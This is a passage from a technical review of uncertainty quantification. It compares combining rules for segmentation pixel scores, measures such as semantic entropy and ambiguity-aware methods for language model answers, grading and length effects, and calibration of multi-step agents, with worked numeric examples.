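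On a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, the ranking of two methods reversed as the training set grew. With 50 training examples, MC Dropout was almost certainly better than a deep ensemble, but with 200, the ensemble was almost certainly better. On a dataset about the strength of concrete, the probability that MC Dropout was better with 200 examples was 0.45, which is too close to 0.5 to tell which method was better.

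They also compute a *minimum detectable difference*, the smallest true gap at which a new experiment has an 80% chance of ranking the better method first. It is about 0.84 times the standard deviation of the difference between two single results. On their synthetic data with 50 examples, MC Dropout had an average CRPS of 0.192 and the ensemble 0.206, with standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.017. The detectable difference is about 0.84 × √(0.015² + 0.017²), or 0.019, which is larger than the gap of 0.014. After fifty repetitions, it is almost certain that MC Dropout is better on average, but the ensemble would still win about a quarter of single runs of the comparison. With 500 examples, the gap is 0.021 and the detectable difference is only about 0.005.

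Whether a real gap between methods matters depends on its consequences in the intended use. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares model rankings on various metrics with rankings by the value of the decisions the models lead to. For decisions about when to abstain, a metric built from that decision matched the ranking by decision value most closely on every dataset. The paper recommends keeping general metrics such as the Brier score and calibration error as additional information, but not as the main evidence that a method is good.

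Ranks alone can mislead, as the CIFAR-10 results show. DDU ranked first at detecting far OOD sets, with an AUROC of 0.935 to the deep ensemble's 0.929. That gap of 0.006 is larger than the variation between seeds, which was at most 0.002 for either method, but using the ensemble instead would hardly change how a detector performs. In active learning, the ensemble ranked first with an average accuracy of 83.1%, while DDU averaged 67.3%. A team that chose DDU for active learning because it ranked first in OOD detection would therefore lose almost 16 percentage points of accuracy.

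## Combining pixel scores in image segmentation

A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, for example to outline a tumour in a scan or the road in a street scene. Its uncertainty scores therefore form a map with one value per pixel. But a radiologist reviews whole scans, so a system that rejects images, flags them or selects them for labelling needs one number per image. Several methods can combine the pixel scores into that number, and they can rank the same images differently.

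### Sums, averages, patches and thresholds

Suppose two scans have 100 × 100 pixels each, and a pixel's score is the probability that its label is wrong. In scan A, the model marks a nodule of 40 × 40 pixels, and the 156 pixels just inside the nodule's border score 0.4 each. In scan B, it marks a nodule of 10 × 10 pixels, and all 100 score 0.5. Every other pixel in both scans scores 0.

| Rule | Scan A | Scan B | More uncertain |
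|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over the image | 62.4 | 50 | A |
| Average over the image | 0.0062 | 0.0050 | A |
| Average over the worst patch of 10 × 10 pixels | 0.076 | 0.5 | B |
| Average of scores above 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | B |
| Average over the marked nodule | 0.039 | 0.5 | B |

The sum is higher for scan A only because a larger nodule has a longer border. Averaging over the image doesn't help, because it divides both sums by the same number of pixels. In *VALUES*, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) found that the summed uncertainty in real lung scans rose with nodule size, and that dividing the sum by nodule size removed the relationship. They warn that active learning with such a sum may simply select images of large objects.

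The loss determines whether the sum ranks the scans correctly. If a technician has to correct every wrong pixel, the sum is the right score, because it is the expected number of corrections. But segmentation studies usually judge quality by the *Dice score*, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and the true object, divided by the total of their sizes. If all the errors in the example are background pixels marked as nodule, the Dice score is 0.98 for scan A and 0.67 for scan B. Scan B's segmentation is then worse, so the sum ranks the two scans in the wrong order.

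The alternatives have weaknesses too. Scoring an image by its worst patch misses uncertainty spread thinly over the image, and the score depends on the patch size. A one-pixel patch gives the highest single score, while a patch as large as the image gives the global average. Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues point out in *Better than Average* (2026) that a thresholded average can fall when every pixel becomes more uncertain. With a threshold of 0.7, two pixels scoring 0.9 and 0.65 give an average of 0.9, because only the first counts. If both scores rise by 0.1, the second pixel passes the threshold and the average drops to 0.875.

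### Four components and five tasks

Kahl and colleagues divide an uncertainty method for segmentation into four components: the network architecture, the way of producing predictions, the uncertainty measure and the combining rule. They argue that studies often improve one component and leave the others at a simple default, so it is unclear where a gain comes from. In their tests, they fixed the architecture for each dataset and varied the other three components.

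The study compared a plain softmax network, MC Dropout and an ensemble of five networks with two other methods. Test-time augmentation flips the image or adds noise to it, then compares the network's predictions for the different versions. A stochastic segmentation network learns to produce several plausible segmentations of the same image.

The tests used three kinds of data:

- Artificial 3D images of spheres and cubes, in which the researchers controlled both kinds of uncertainty. Blurred borders and three simulated annotators created ambiguity, and new shapes, colours and positions made test images unfamiliar.
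- CT scans of lung nodules, each outlined by four annotators. In one version the unfamiliar nodules lacked the solid texture of the training nodules, and in the other they were malignant instead of benign.
- Street scenes from a computer game, with real street scenes as the unfamiliar images. To create ambiguity, the researchers swapped the labels of five classes, such as roads and cars, for alternative labels a third of the time.

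OOD detection, active learning and failure detection need one score per image. Failure detection is selective prediction with 1 minus the Dice score as the loss. The other two tasks, calibration and predicting where annotators disagree, work on individual pixels, so they need no rule for combining scores.

### Which measure suits which task

Epistemic measures were consistently above average at OOD detection and mostly beat total uncertainty. They also generally led in active learning, except on the malignant nodules. In the image-classification benchmarks, by contrast, total uncertainty did at least as well. The difference may arise because the segmentation experiment favors rules that pick out unfamiliar images. Kahl and colleagues selected images from a pool of familiar and unfamiliar ones, retrained the model once and tested it only on unfamiliar images. Even so, the gains over random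 choice were marginal on the malignant nodules and the street scenes.

Total uncertainty gave the best calibration on average across methods, but its advantage varied. For the ensemble on familiar lung scans from the texture experiment, the calibration error was 0.20 with total uncertainty, 0.27 with aleatoric uncertainty and 0.29 with epistemic uncertainty. On familiar street scenes, the error was 0.16 with either total or aleatoric uncertainty and 0.21 with epistemic uncertainty.

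Aleatoric measures were best at predicting where annotators disagree, and the stochastic segmentation network did this particularly well. Its samples are alternative segmentations that could all be valid, so mutual information between the samples and the label is an aleatoric measure for this network, whereas in an ensemble it is an epistemic one. On familiar street scenes, the measure's correlation with the variation in the labels was 0.70, compared with 0.27 for the ensemble's aleatoric measure. However, the network segmented these scenes less accurately, with a Dice score of 0.65 against 0.72 for the ensemble, and it was poor at failure detection.

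No measure was consistently best at detecting failures. Total uncertainty performed above average on familiar images, but epistemic measures did better on the lung scans and aleatoric measures did better on the street scenes. Kahl and colleagues suggest that the large areas with swapped labels caused many of the failures in the street scenes, which would favour aleatoric measures.

Across all the tasks, the ensemble was the most robust method. Test-time augmentation could often replace it and requires training only one network. Two well-known papers had claimed that test-time augmentation captures aleatoric uncertainty, and another had claimed that it captures epistemic uncertainty. In these tests, its mutual information behaved much like the ensemble's, which supports the epistemic interpretation.

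### Ambiguity makes separation more useful

On the artificial data, aleatoric and epistemic measures largely behaved as theory predicts. The table lists the AUROC of the ensemble's measures for detecting unfamiliar images in that data, under the worst-patch rule.

| Where the ambiguity was | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| In the training images | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
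| In the training images and the familiar test images | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.85 |

When no images are ambiguous, the choice of uncertainty measure makes no difference to OOD detection. When some familiar images are blurred, total uncertainty is high for both the blurred and the unfamiliar images, so it no longer distinguishes them. Mutual information still does, because the trained networks predict similar class probabilities at blurred borders. A team whose images are rarely ambiguous therefore gains little from using separate measures for OOD detection.

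The separation was less clear on real lung scans. In the texture experiment, the ensemble's aleatoric measure correlated with annotator disagreement at 0.49 and its epistemic measure at 0.39, compared with 0.84 and 0.51 on the artificial data. Annotators and networks both disagree mostly about the exact border of a lung nodule, so both measures highlight the same pixels. In the street scenes, where the ambiguity covered whole objects, the epistemic measure correlated negatively with the ambiguity (−0.23). Kahl and colleagues conclude that neither the separation nor its benefit should be taken for granted on real data.

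### When the combining rule matters more than the measure

In the street scenes, the components depend closely on each other. The table gives the AUROC for detecting real street scenes with a model trained on scenes from the game. All the images are the same size, so summing their pixel scores ranks them in the same order as the global average.

| Method | Measure | Worst patch | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
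| MC Dropout | Total | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| MC Dropout | Epistemic | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Deep ensemble | Total | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Deep ensemble | Epistemic | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Test-time augmentation | Total | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Test-time augmentation | Epistemic | 0.93 | 0.94 |

With the ensemble's total uncertainty, changing only the combining rule from the worst patch to the alternative raises the AUROC from well below chance to 0.72. The worst patch probably does poorly because familiar scenes also contain highly ambiguous regions, so almost every image has a very uncertain patch. The two rules do equally well with the ensemble's mutual information, which mostly leaves out ambiguity that the networks have learned. But mutual information doesn't help with MC Dropout, so a team needs to consider the method when choosing a measure.

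For failure detection on the familiar street scenes, the combining rule mattered more than the measure. With the sum, the ensemble's area under the risk-coverage curve was 0.240 for total, 0.241 for aleatoric and 0.257 for epistemic uncertainty, where lower is better. With the worst patch, all three areas were between 0.264 and 0.267, worse than any of the results with the sum.

The better rule can also change between two versions of the same dataset. With the ensemble's total uncertainty, the worst patch gave an AUROC of 0.91 for detecting malignant nodules, and the thresholded average gave 0.72. For nodules with an unfamiliar texture, the worst patch gave 0.55 and the thresholded average 0.66. Kahl and colleagues recommend testing several rules, which takes little extra work because the rule is applied after the network has produced its map.

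### Comparing whole segmentations

Total uncertainty should rank inputs best for selective prediction when it is calculated with the task loss. A sum or average of pixel entropies doesn't estimate the expected Dice loss, so this result doesn't apply to it. This may partly explain why no kind of pixel uncertainty was consistently best at failure detection.

A more direct approach is to compare the ensemble members' segmentations. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, calculated the Dice score for each of the ten pairs of masks from five networks and used the average as a confidence score. Each comparison treats one network's mask as the prediction and another's as the truth, so the average estimates the Dice score itself.

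Suppose two networks agree on a nodule except for a border one pixel wide. If one marks 40 × 40 pixels and the other 38 × 38, their Dice score is 0.95. If they mark 10 × 10 and 8 × 8 pixels, it is 0.78. The pairwise score should be lower for the small nodule, because a one-pixel border error also reduces the true Dice score more for a small object.

Zenk and colleagues compared this score with pixel-based rules, an OOD detector and a network trained to predict the Dice score. They used scans of brain tumours, hearts, prostates, kidneys and COVID-19 lesions, and most of the test sets included images from new scanners, hospitals or patient groups. The pairwise score from the ensemble consistently performed best. But like other ensemble scores, it misses errors that all the networks share.

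### Ten datasets without a single winner

Guarino and colleagues compared combining rules on ten pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, including street scenes, lung scans, tissue samples, microorganisms and crops. In the main experiment, every pixel score was the entropy of the average MC Dropout prediction, so the measure was always total uncertainty. Besides averages, patches and thresholds, they tested rules that use the predicted segmentation:

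- The *class average* takes the average uncertainty in each predicted class except the background, then averages over the classes.
- The *foreground-matched average* uses only the most uncertain pixels, and as many of them as the predicted objects contain.

They also proposed three scores that measure the share of an image's total uncertainty that lies in clusters, along sharp edges or in areas of varied values. These scores describe where the uncertainty is rather than how much there is, so the share in clusters stays the same if every pixel becomes twice as uncertain.

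Their *combined score* uses thirteen ordinary scores and these three pattern scores. They fit a mixture of Gaussians to the sixteen scores of familiar images, then rate a new image by how improbable its scores are under that mixture. An image can therefore count as unusual because its uncertainty is very low. The table shows the AUROC for OOD detection on six of the ten pairs and the average over all ten.

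| Unfamiliar images | Global average | Class average | Foreground-matched average | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real street scenes | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Malignant nodules | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Nodules with a new texture | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Tissue from another centre | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Crops and weeds, handheld camera | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
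| Single-celled organisms instead of worms | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Average over all ten pairs | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

The combined score improves on the global average by a mean of 0.19, about as much as the ensemble gained on the street scenes by switching from total to epistemic uncertainty when pixel scores were summed. But the difference ranges from a gain of 0.62 on the crop images to a loss of 0.35 on the tissue samples, so no rule is best on every dataset.

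The global average does very well at detecting malignant nodules, the unfamiliar images here, partly because they are larger than benign ones. Its sensitivity to size, which was a flaw in the example with two scans, helps with this task but not with finding bad segmentations. On the same scans, its excess area under the risk-coverage curve was 0.10, twice the 0.05 of the foreground-matched average.

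Over all ten pairs, the excess area for failure detection averaged 0.16 for the global average, 0.13 for the class average, 0.10 for the foreground-matched average and 0.09 for the combined score. The foreground-matched average nevertheless had the best average rank. On the tissue samples, the combined score was worse than chance at detecting images from another centre, but its excess area for failure detection was much smaller than that of the global average, 0.21 against 0.36. The tissue images with unusual uncertainty were often badly segmented but didn't usually come from the other centre.

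Guarino and colleagues repeated the comparison with plain softmax scores and, on fewer datasets, with ensembles and test-time augmentation. Rules that use the predicted segmentation and the combined score generally remained near the top. The exact order is less certain because some test sets are small. Four of the ten pairs have only 25 familiar images, and another has only 20 unfamiliar ones. The significance tests compare results from 500 random resamples of these images. Resampling adds no new images, so the tests can make small differences look more certain than they are. The combined score needs a representative set of familiar images to fit its distribution, which a team with few scans may not have.

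## Uncertainty in text generated by language models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, so it works like a classifier that makes a series of predictions. The entropy of each prediction is easy to compute, but the entropy over whole answers is not, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different answers of ten tokens.

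Even if we could compute this entropy, it would often measure the wrong thing. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are different token sequences with the same meaning, so the entropy may be high even if a model always names the right capital of Australia. A request to name a desert animal has many right answers, so a language model that splits its probability over ten animals may always be right, whereas an image classifier that splits its probability evenly over ten classes will probably be wrong. The entropy may also come from an ambiguous question, such as when "that building" was constructed, which nobody can answer without knowing which building the user means.

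*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four places where randomness can enter: the input, the model's parameters, the token probabilities and the procedure that picks tokens. Ensembles capture randomness in the parameters, but they require training several versions of a very large model. Most methods instead draw several answers from one fixed model. These answers come from a single predictive distribution, so their spread reflects total uncertainty and doesn't show how much of it would disappear with more knowledge.

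### Semantic entropy on ten answers

Kuhn and colleagues introduced *semantic entropy* in 2023 to account for answers that have the same meaning but different wording. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.

| Wording | Number of answers | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 | Canberra |
| It's Canberra | 2 | Canberra |
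| The capital is Canberra | 1 | Canberra |
| Sydney | 2 | Sydney |
| It's Sydney | 1 | Sydney |
| Melbourne | 1 | Melbourne |

A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, compares the answers. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. This gives three groups with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or 0.90 nats. The entropy over the six wordings is 1.70 nats. The difference of 0.80 nats is uncertainty about phrasing, which does not affect whether the answer is right. Some versions of semantic entropy use the token probabilities of the answers in each group instead of the shares.

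The result depends on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. If a single token decides the answer, halving the temperature squares the three probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. They become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the semantic entropy falls to 0.59 nats, although the model itself has not changed. Scores are therefore comparable only at the same temperature.

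Other measures also use agreement between sampled answers. The simplest counts the groups, which gives 3 here. The *degree matrix* measure is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers, including each answer paired with itself. If similarity is 1 within groups and 0 between them, the measure equals 1 − (6² + 3² + 1²)/10², or 0.54. This is the Brier measure of total uncertainty applied to meanings instead of classes, so choosing between it and semantic entropy is again a choice of loss. The *eigenvalue* measure, computed from the same similarities, equals the number of groups when all similarities are 0 or 1, and can fall between whole numbers when some answers are only partly alike.

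### Token probabilities, stated confidence and probes

Methods based on token probabilities can estimate the uncertainty of an answer without sampling other answers. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is 0.36, and its uncertainty is −ln 0.36, or 1.02 nats. Longer answers usually have lower probabilities, so many methods divide the uncertainty by the number of tokens, which gives 0.34 here. Both require access to token probabilities, which some companies don't provide for their models.

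Hybrid methods combine token probabilities with agreement among sampled answers. CoCoA multiplies the uncertainty of the chosen answer by its average dissimilarity to the sampled ones. Semantic density measures how much of the sampled probability belongs to answers close in meaning to the chosen one.

Another way to measure uncertainty is to show the model its own answer and ask for a probability between 0 and 1 that it is correct. A related measure, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether the answer is true. A *probe* instead uses the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. It is usually a small classifier trained on questions or answers that people have labelled, and it can produce a score before the model has written anything.

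### Splitting uncertainty by clarifying the question

Hou and colleagues proposed input clarification in 2024 as a way to split a language model's total uncertainty without training an ensemble. They keep the model fixed and vary the question. A language model writes several versions of the question, each more specific than the original, and the fixed model answers each one.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) uses the question of how many levels Pac-Man has as an example. The question has two valid answers because the game has 256 levels in total, but only 21 before the difficulty stops rising. Suppose the model gives the right number a probability of 0.9 and the other number 0.1, whichever way the question is clarified. If both readings are equally likely, averaging the two predictions gives each number a probability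 of 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. The average entropy after clarification is 0.33 nats. Clarification would therefore remove 0.37 nats, the part due to the ambiguous question, and the remaining 0.33 comes from the model's uncertainty about the answers to the clarified questions.

The calculation is the same as for mutual information in an ensemble, but the disagreement is between versions of a question rather than between networks, so it indicates ambiguity instead of missing knowledge. The split is only as good as the clarifications, because it leaves out any reading that the language model doesn't generate. The remaining uncertainty can also include more than missing knowledge. For example, answers to a clear request for any desert animal would still vary.

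### One question in three versions

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measures how ambiguity and multiple valid answers affect existing scores. The researchers started from questions with several valid answers and made three versions of each:

- A version with one right answer, such as which football club was the first to win three named European cups.
- A version that accepts any of several answers, such as a request for one of the two main factions in the English Civil War.
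- An ambiguous version that nobody can answer without more information, for example because "those tournaments" replaces the names of the cups.

GPT-5 drafted the questions, and graduate students accepted, edited or rejected each one. They edited 218 of 592 ambiguous questions because the drafts often removed too much or too little context. The final dataset has 539 sets of three questions.

The researchers tested 16 methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. They scored each method by its *prediction rejection ratio*, which is 0 for random rejection and 1 for a perfect ranking. This ratio is 1 minus the normalised area from selective prediction, but with at most 75% of the answers rejected. For ambiguous questions, the researchers counted a request for clarification as correct and any committed answer as an error. The models almost never asked for clarification,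 so the researchers mixed these questions with the single-answer ones. The table averages the results over the five models and over the methods in each family. Each of the first three rows covers five methods, and the last row covers one.

| Family | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
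| Agreement | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Hybrid, including semantic entropy | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

Every method did best, on average, when missing knowledge was the only source of uncertainty. Semantic density scored highest on single-answer questions, at 0.64, but dropped to 0.38 when all three versions were mixed. A plain average of the negative log probabilities of sampled answers then scored highest, at 0.43, just ahead of semantic entropy.

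When a question has several valid answers, even correct answers get high uncertainty scores. If a model divides its probability evenly among eight valid animals, whichever one it gives has an uncertainty of ln 8, or 2.08 nats, regardless of how accurate the model is on the subject. Ten samples that each name a different animal have a semantic entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. That is much higher than the 0.90 nats for the question about the capital of Australia, where four of the ten answers were wrong. Grouping answers by meaning doesn't solve this problem, because it only merges different wordings of the same answer.

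Uncertainty scores were lower for answers to ambiguous questions than for wrong answers to clear ones, although the user had no reason to trust either. The models asked for clarification on at most 3.5% of the ambiguous questions, and three of the five never did. They usually settled on one reading and kept to it, so their answers were consistent and had high probability under the model.

Results differed between models in ways the averages don't show. When questions had several right answers, four methods performed slightly better on Llama 3.1 8B, as did seven on Qwen 2.5 14B. The researchers suggest that a small model may have learned only one valid answer and repeat it, while a larger one has learned several and switches between them. This explanation fits the results for Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, where multiple valid answers hurt the performance of all 16 methods more than ambiguity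 did.

For GPT-4.1, the evidence that ambiguity is a problem also depends on the metric. Adding ambiguous questions changed the AUROC of 12 of the 16 methods by less than 0.05, whereas multiple valid answers lowered AUROC by at least 0.068 for every method. Adding the ambiguous questions also raised the share of GPT-4.1's answers that count as errors from about 5% to over 50%, so the two rejection ratios were measured on quite different tasks.

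Stated confidence varied the most. For GPT-4.1, it scored 0.855 on single-answer questions, far above the next best method at 0.605. But GPT-4.1 got only 28 of those questions wrong, so the score depends on how the method ranked those few errors. On questions with several right answers, its score fell to 0.295 for GPT-4.1. For Llama 3.3 70B, it fell from 0.764 to 0.076, little better than random rejection.

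The two newest models in the study, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, don't provide token probabilities, so the researchers tested only stated confidence and four agreement measures on them. On single-answer questions, the best agreement measure scored higher than stated confidence, at 0.745 versus 0.625 for GPT-5.4 and 0.623 versus 0.478 for GPT-5.6. With all three versions mixed, stated confidence scored higher, at 0.542 versus 0.385 for GPT-5.4 and 0.422 versus 0.277 for GPT-5.6. A team that uses such models and receives many unclear questions should therefore consider stated confidence, even though agreement works better on clear questions.

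### Using ambiguity to predict errors

If ambiguity distorts uncertainty scores, correcting for it might help them predict errors better. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite a proof by Tomov and colleagues that agreement between answers reliably tracks epistemic uncertainty only when there is no aleatoric uncertainty. They therefore trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a question is ambiguous. A second model predicted errors from uncertainty scores by combining two small networks, one for ambiguous questions and one for unambiguous ones. If the probability of ambiguity is 0.3, the prediction is 0.3 times the output of the first network plus 0.7 times that of the second.

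The researchers tested six measures and their combination on five language models. The table shows the prediction rejection ratio for Qwen3 14B on AmbigQA, where more than half of the questions are ambiguous, and on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions that are mostly clear. "True labels" marks results that use ambiguity labels the researchers treated as correct instead of the classifier's estimates. People labelled the AmbigQA questions, and a language model labelled the TriviaQA questions.

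| Dataset | Scores used | Without ambiguity | Estimated ambiguity | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA | CoCoA | 0.538 | 0.553 | 0.553 |
| AmbigQA | All six | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA | CoCoA | 0.753 | 0.773 | 0.752 |
| TriviaQA | All six | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

With estimated ambiguity, semantic entropy gained about 0.1 on both datasets, but the combination of all six measures gained at most 0.016. Estimated ambiguity often helped more than the true labels, which is odd because the classifier was mediocre, with an AUROC of about 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label.

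Another explanation is that the estimate also contains information about errors. The classifier draws on several uncertainty scores and on features of the sampled answers, which a predictor with only one score lacks. Results for a measure based on repeated prompting support this explanation. On TriviaQA, its ratio was 0.204 without ambiguity information, 0.196 with the true labels and 0.568 with the estimates. The true labels didn't help, so the large gain must have come from something else in the estimate. The columns with true labels therefore better show what ambiguity itself adds, which is a moderate gain for semantic entropy and very little for the combination. The researchers also warn that their scores may be optimistic because they chose training settings using the same questions on which they report results.

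This study and *Why Don't You Know?* differ on whether an uncertainty score should be high or low for an ambiguous question. Staliūnaitė and colleagues count any valid answer as correct, so the score should be low if the model gives one. In the other study, any direct answer is an error, so the score should be high. A method that gives each question a single score can't do well on both tests. A team has to decide whether its system should answer based on one reasonable reading or ask the user what they meant.

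### Asking before answering medical questions

Asking for clarification is safer when misreading a question could harm someone. A person who wants to know whether they can take ibuprofen may not mention a condition that makes it dangerous. *Mind the Ambiguity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects such questions and requests the missing details before it answers.

They took clear questions from three medical datasets and had a language model rewrite them by leaving out clinical details, replacing specific descriptions with vague ones or adding mild contradictions. They then trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token of the question. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

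Across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three test sets, the probe distinguished vague questions from clear ones with an AUROC between 0.89 and 1.00, compared with 0.45 to 0.62 for semantic entropy and 0.44 to 0.83 for asking the model directly. The probe took just over a second per question, including the time to generate an answer, while semantic entropy took at least ten seconds. When Liu and colleagues trained the probe on one dataset and tested it on another, its AUROC stayed above 0.85.

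The near-perfect results are probably due in part to how the questions were written. A language model wrote all the vague ones, and the probe may partly be detecting that model's style. Testing on a different dataset doesn't rule this out, because all three test sets used the same rewriting procedure. On AmbigQA, where people labelled ambiguity in real user questions, the classifier by Staliūnaitė and colleagues reached at most 0.73 for any model.

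Liu and colleagues also tested whether asking for clarification before answering improves the answers. Whenever the probe's score exceeded 0.5, they replaced the vague question with the original clear one, as if the user had supplied the missing details. Accuracy rose by an average of 9.5 percentage points, for example from 48.6% to 59.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B on one dataset. But this test contained only vague questions, so a system that always asked for clarification would have received the clear version of every question. The result shows that clarification helps, but not that the probe avoids unnecessary requests for it. Real users may also leave out needed details even when asked.

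### Quiz questions, mathematics and code

The studies on ambiguity all use question answering. Ou and colleagues tested 16 methods on TriviaQA, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (164 short programming problems). They used two small Qwen3 models, two small Llama 3.2 models and DeepSeek-V3. In the main comparison, the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

The degree matrix and eigenvalue measures ranked best on average across tasks and seven metrics on the four small models. The AUROCs for detecting errors vary considerably, which this average hides. BSDetector, in the last row, combines agreement between answers with the model's own rating of its answer.

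| Method | Quiz, Qwen3 4B | Quiz, Llama 3B | Maths, Qwen3 4B | Maths, Llama 3B | Code, Qwen3 4B | Code, Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Degree matrix | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| P(True) | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| BSDetector | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.47 |

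Agreement worked well for the Llama model, but P(True) did better than agreement on all three tasks for the Qwen model. On quiz questions, P(True) was among the best methods for Qwen and no better than chance for Llama, so the model mattered as much as the task. Ou and colleagues point out that self-assessment methods need a model that can judge its own answers.

No method worked reliably on code. The test has only 164 problems, which gives standard errors of about 0.04 to 0.05, so many of the differences could be due to chance. A measure that groups answers by meaning is also hard to apply to programs, because two programs can look completely different and do the same thing. Running them on the same inputs and comparing the outputs would be a more natural test of agreement.

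Error detection on mathematics improved when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. For the smallest Qwen model, the AUROC of the degree matrix measure rose from 0.46 to 0.88 and that of BSDetector from 0.35 to 0.93. Better uncertainty estimates don't explain all of this improvement, because the two AUROCs were computed on very different sets of answers. The scores imply that the model solved only 2% or 3% of the problems without reasoning and about 70% with it. On code, reasoning made error detection slightly worse on average.

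### How judges and answer length affect the results

To test an uncertainty score on text, researchers must first decide which answers are correct. Exact matching would reject "It's Canberra" if the reference answer is "Canberra", so most researchers use a language model or a trained similarity score to check answers.

The choice of judge can change the results substantially. Staliūnaitė and colleagues graded the same answers with a small language model and with AlignScore, a model trained to check factual consistency. On AmbigQA, the small model accepted 62% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 66% of those from a version tuned to give more varied answers. AlignScore accepted 43% and 40%, reversing their ranking. In one case, AlignScore rejected "2001" because the reference answer was "2001 fiscal year". On TriviaQA, where the questions are clearer, the two judges differed by less than three percentage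 points for both versions.

A judge that makes random mistakes mainly adds noise, but one whose mistakes depend on length can favour particular methods. For example, a model might answer every question correctly, half in one word and half in a full sentence, while the judge wrongly rejects the full sentences. Sequence probability gives longer answers higher uncertainty, so it could reach an AUROC close to 1 even though the model made no errors. A score divided by length would lose most of this false advantage and look worse.

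*Why Don't You Know?* guards well against grading errors and differences in answer length. GPT-5 graded the answers, and a person agreed with at least 98% of its labels for each type of question in a sample of 450. The models had to answer in one short sentence, and answers to the three versions of a question had similar lengths. Both problems would be harder to avoid in longer texts, since an essay can contain both correct and incorrect paragraphs.

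Methods can also differ in which answers they score. In the mathematics test by Ou and colleagues, the smallest Qwen model's average accuracy over all rejection rates was 13% with stated confidence and 2% with sequence probability. If the model had solved only 2.5% of the problems, even a perfect ranking of its answers would have given an average below 12%. The answers scored with stated confidence must therefore have been more accurate, perhaps because asking for a confidence changed the prompt. Part of the method's apparent advantage on this metric thus came from more accurate answers rather than better uncertainty estimates.

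### Agents that act in many steps

An agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as searching the web or running a program, and reading the results. Its uncertainty score can refer to the next step or to the whole run. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that good uncertainty estimates for individual steps don't guarantee a good estimate for the whole run.

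Calibrated confidence in each step does not determine how often an agent's whole run succeeds. Suppose a run has ten steps and succeeds only if all are right, and the agent has 90% confidence in each step and is right 90% of the time. If errors are independent, 35% of runs succeed (0.9¹⁰). If errors always occur together in the same runs, 90% succeed. If each run contains exactly one error, none do. The step scores are perfectly calibrated in all three cases, but multiplying them always gives 35%. In practice, errors are linked because each step builds on earlier ones.

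Some of the uncertainty also comes from outside the model. A search engine may return an outdated page or a website may change during the task, and examining the model can't reveal this. Lin and colleagues add that a confidence score at the end of a run comes too late to prevent a mistake. They argue that the decision to step in during a run should depend on whether doing so would change the outcome. There is less reason to interrupt a run that is likely to fail anyway than one that a single question to the user could save.

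Calibration during a run can be measured by comparing the agent's confidence with the actual outcome at several checkpoints. Suppose an agent always gives its run a 70% chance of success. Of 200 runs checked early on, 80% succeed, but of the 100 still going later, only 50% do. Across all 300 checks, 210 (70%) belong to successful runs, so the agent looks perfectly calibrated. Calculating the error separately at each checkpoint shows that it is underconfident early on and overconfident later.

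Lin and colleagues tested this on four models in runs of up to 50 steps, and pooling did hide overconfidence that appeared only late. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that uses only the number of the current step. A team that wants to rely on an agent's own confidence should therefore first check that it beats this baseline.

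## How to choose a measure for a given decision

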